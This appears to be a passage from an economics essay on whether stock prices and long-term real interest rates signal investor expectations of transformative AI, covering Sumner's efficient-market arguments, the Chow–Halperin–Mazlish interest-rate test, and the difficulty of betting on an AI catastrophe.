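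Sumner said the episode should weaken belief in the EMH, "but only a little bit". The United States had 15 known cases on 20 February, China was bringing its epidemic under control, and SARS had done little damage outside China. One pessimist whose warnings were widely shared was right that a pandemic was coming, but also said that only supernatural means could stop the disease, and China soon stopped it. Sumner's main reason was that he could not see how to use the market's mistake. Investors might just as easily overreact next time, and he knew no way to tell in advance whether a few well-informed people had seen further than everyone else or only believed they had.

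A commenter, Matthias Görgens, thought this missed the real difficulty, which was that the rationalists had used public information. Another, Thomas Sewell, replied that at least one of them had also wrongly raised the alarm about the last three outbreaks. A third had shorted the market himself, but took only a very small position because he believed too strongly in efficient markets. His case is awkward for Sumner, because prices can't reflect what people know if their faith in prices stops them from trading on it.

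Sumner also conceded that the pessimists were right that Americans should have taken the virus far more seriously, but he wrote that being right about policy is different from being right about the EMH. A government that took comfort from share prices in February 2020 would have made a serious mistake, even if no investor could have known to bet against them. People who cite calm markets as a reason not to worry about AI are relying on prices in the way that failed in 2020.

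### Why high share prices need not mean fast growth

Even a perfectly efficient share price would be a poor measure of expected growth, because shareholders own only the part of the gains that companies keep. *How will artificial intelligence affect real interest rates?* (2023), a post on Marginal Revolution, the blog Cowen co-writes, argued that owners of capital miss most of the gains from fundamental innovations, and offered Gutenberg as an example. If AI produced benefits worth $1 trillion a year and companies kept a tenth of them, their profits would be $100 billion, the same as if the benefits were worth $200 billion and companies kept half.

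The profits that would justify AI share prices are also small relative to the whole economy. Yearly profit of $355 billion could justify a $3 trillion valuation for Nvidia. That is a little over 1% of American GDP, or roughly what the economy adds in seven months of ordinary growth.

Faster growth also raises the discount rate. In the standard textbook model, the real interest rate (the interest rate after subtracting expected inflation) is

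r = ρ + γg

where ρ is people's impatience, g is the growth rate of consumption, and γ measures how much people dislike having uneven consumption over time. People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now, so borrowers must offer them more. If dividends also grow at g, and investors ask nothing extra for risk, the price of a share divided by its yearly dividend is

1/(r − g) = 1/(ρ + (γ − 1)g)

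With ρ at 2% and γ at 2, growth of 2% a year gives a ratio of 25. Raising growth to 5% cuts the ratio to about 14, so the share loses 43% of its value when investors learn that its dividends will grow faster forever. If γ is 1, the ratio is 50 at any growth rate. Faster growth raises the ratio only if γ is below 1.

The true value may be close to the dividing line. In the interview that Sumner discussed in May 2026, Halperin said that he and his co-authors estimate that interest rates rise roughly one for one with growth. Sumner had once thought AI might solve America's public debt problem, but he quoted with approval Halperin's reply that faster growth brings in more tax but also raises the interest the government pays on new debt, so the debt gets no easier to repay.

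A company can still gain from AI if its profits outgrow the economy. If γ is 1 and growth rises from 2% to 5% for ten years, the discount rate rises from 4% to 7%, which cuts the present value of $100 due in ten years from about $68 to $51. The payment would have to be a third larger to be worth as much as before, but the economy would also be about a third larger than it would have been at 2% growth. A company whose profits only kept pace with the economy would therefore gain nothing. Nvidia's high price suggests that investors expect it to take a growing share of income, which could happen in a booming economy or a sluggish one. *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines* makes a similar case for looking at real interest rates instead, since they affect the price of every asset.

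### What real interest rates imply

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) turned this into a test of whether investors expect transformative AI. People have little reason to save if they think AI is about to make everyone rich or kill everyone. Either belief should push real interest rates up, whereas extinction risk lowers share prices and faster growth may raise or lower them. In an earlier forum post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that real rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low, and concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it.

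Rates have risen since the pandemic but remain far below the level the model requires. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), a podcast recorded on 31 March, Halperin put the 30-year real rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 or 25 years. With ρ at 1% and γ at 1, that fits growth of 1.75% a year. He and his co-authors have in mind growth of around 30% a year, which would need a rate of 31%. But he cautioned that growth of 5%, though astounding by recent standards, would be hard to detect in interest rates.

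The test is also weaker against people who think transformative AI is merely possible. Let p be the chance that, by the time a bond matures, its owner will be dead or so rich that the money hardly matters. The bond is then worth 1 − p times what it would otherwise be, so its yearly yield rises by −ln(1 − p)/T, where T is the number of years to maturity. This is the most that a chance of p can raise the yield.

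| Chance of transformative AI before the bond matures | Most it can add to a 10-year rate | Most it can add to a 30-year rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 20% | 2.2 points | 0.7 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |
| 80% | 16.1 points | 5.4 points |

If the 30-year rate would have been 2% without AI, a one-in-five chance of transformative AI could raise it to about 2.75%, the figure Halperin quoted. He thinks the rise since the pandemic probably came from monetary policy and the fight against inflation, and he may be right, but nobody can observe what the rate would have been without AI. Low long-term rates are good evidence that investors don't confidently expect transformative AI soon, but investors could still give it a chance that most people would find alarming.

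Real rates also depend on more than growth. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) note that economists attribute much of the long decline in real rates before the pandemic to ageing populations, cheaper capital goods and heavy saving in emerging economies, as well as slower productivity growth. Any of these could hold rates down while investors grew more optimistic about AI. Marginal Revolution added that real returns seem to have fallen over the centuries despite periods of high productivity such as the 1920s.

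Borrowing by AI companies works in the other direction. Halperin mentioned a Meta bond of about $27 billion and said the demand for money to build data centres was probably already raising rates. This demand would raise rates whether or not the data centres ever made anybody richer. In the Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates, investment, productivity, prices, and more?*, the economist Cristina Arellano expected a limited effect, because technology accounts for about 15% of American output but only 7% of consumption, and the model depends on consumption growth.

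PIMCO, a large bond investor, reported in *Does AI raise or lower neutral rates?* that long-term yields have tended to fall around major model releases since 2023, which is some evidence that AI news lowers rates. Rates could fall if the gains from AI went mainly to people who save most of their income. Sumner has said he finds the assumptions about income distribution in models of this kind implausible. PIMCO's finding is a reason for him to reconsider, but not a strong one, because there have been few major releases and other news moves bond prices on the same days.

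Sumner could accept all of these objections and keep his method. They show that share and bond prices are poor measures of expected growth, which is a reason to find a better measure. He has long wanted the Fed to guide policy using a futures market in NGDP, but those futures would not help here. If the Fed kept NGDP on a steady path, an AI boom would lead to lower inflation rather than higher total spending. A contract that paid out according to real GDP would measure expected growth much more directly.

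### Betting on a catastrophe

Human extinction does pose a problem for Sumner's method, because no contract can pay out after it. Cowen has challenged people who fear an AI catastrophe to short the market if they mean it, which applies Sumner's pragmatic test to the end of the world. The obvious reply is that nobody would be left to collect or spend the winnings.

Someone who believes AI will lead to catastrophe could consistently own Nvidia shares, because they might expect AI companies to do extremely well first. Somebody who shorted Nvidia in June 2023, when it was worth $1 trillion, had lost more than four times their stake by October 2026. They would have recovered only part of that loss in the November crash.

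Betting against bonds avoids part of this problem. If the 30-year real rate rose from 2.75% to 4.75%, a bond that makes a single payment in 30 years would lose about 44% of its value, and a short seller could spend the profit while it was still worth something. But the short seller would profit only if other investors became alarmed before the catastrophe. Someone certain of the danger could instead borrow for 30 years and spend the money now, without waiting for anyone to agree. Banks lend against income or property, however, so a few thousand convinced people could not borrow nearly enough to move the market for government debt.

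Yudkowsky argues that traders therefore have no incentive to price such events. A trader who correctly predicts a bad harvest gets rich and has more money to trade with next year, which is how knowledge gets into prices, but one who correctly predicts extinction gets nothing. *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI* extends the point to explosive growth that everyone shares in, since extra money would be worth far less to people who were already rich. The Japan Times' *What the markets really think about AI* (2025) gave the usual reason for consulting investors, that they have risked money on their convictions, but that reason fails if they gain little or nothing from being right.

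How well market prices would warn of an AI catastrophe depends on how suddenly it comes. If AI became visibly more dangerous over several years, investors who noticed early could sell to those who noticed late, and prices should give some warning. Before a sudden disaster, investors would have no time to do this, so calm markets would be very weak evidence of safety. Sumner's demand for a fund that beats the index can't settle the matter either, because no fund could build a winning record by predicting the end of the world.

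A simpler objection is that traders haven't thought about the question. In the comments on *AGI and the EMH*, people discussed the claim that trading firms' internal messages contain nothing about AI timelines and interest rates. One commenter argued that if traders had examined the possibility of an AI takeoff and found no way to profit from it, the firms would have left signs of thinking very hard about it.

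That was more plausible in 2023 than it is now. In February 2026 an essay by Citrini, written as a memo from June 2028, described AI wiping out white-collar jobs and consumer spending. The stock market fell at about the same time, and some people blamed the essay. Halperin took the episode as a sign of how far ahead investors look. But if the essay did cause the fall, the episode is questionable evidence for the EMH, because the memo was fiction and Halperin himself doubted that its economics were coherent.
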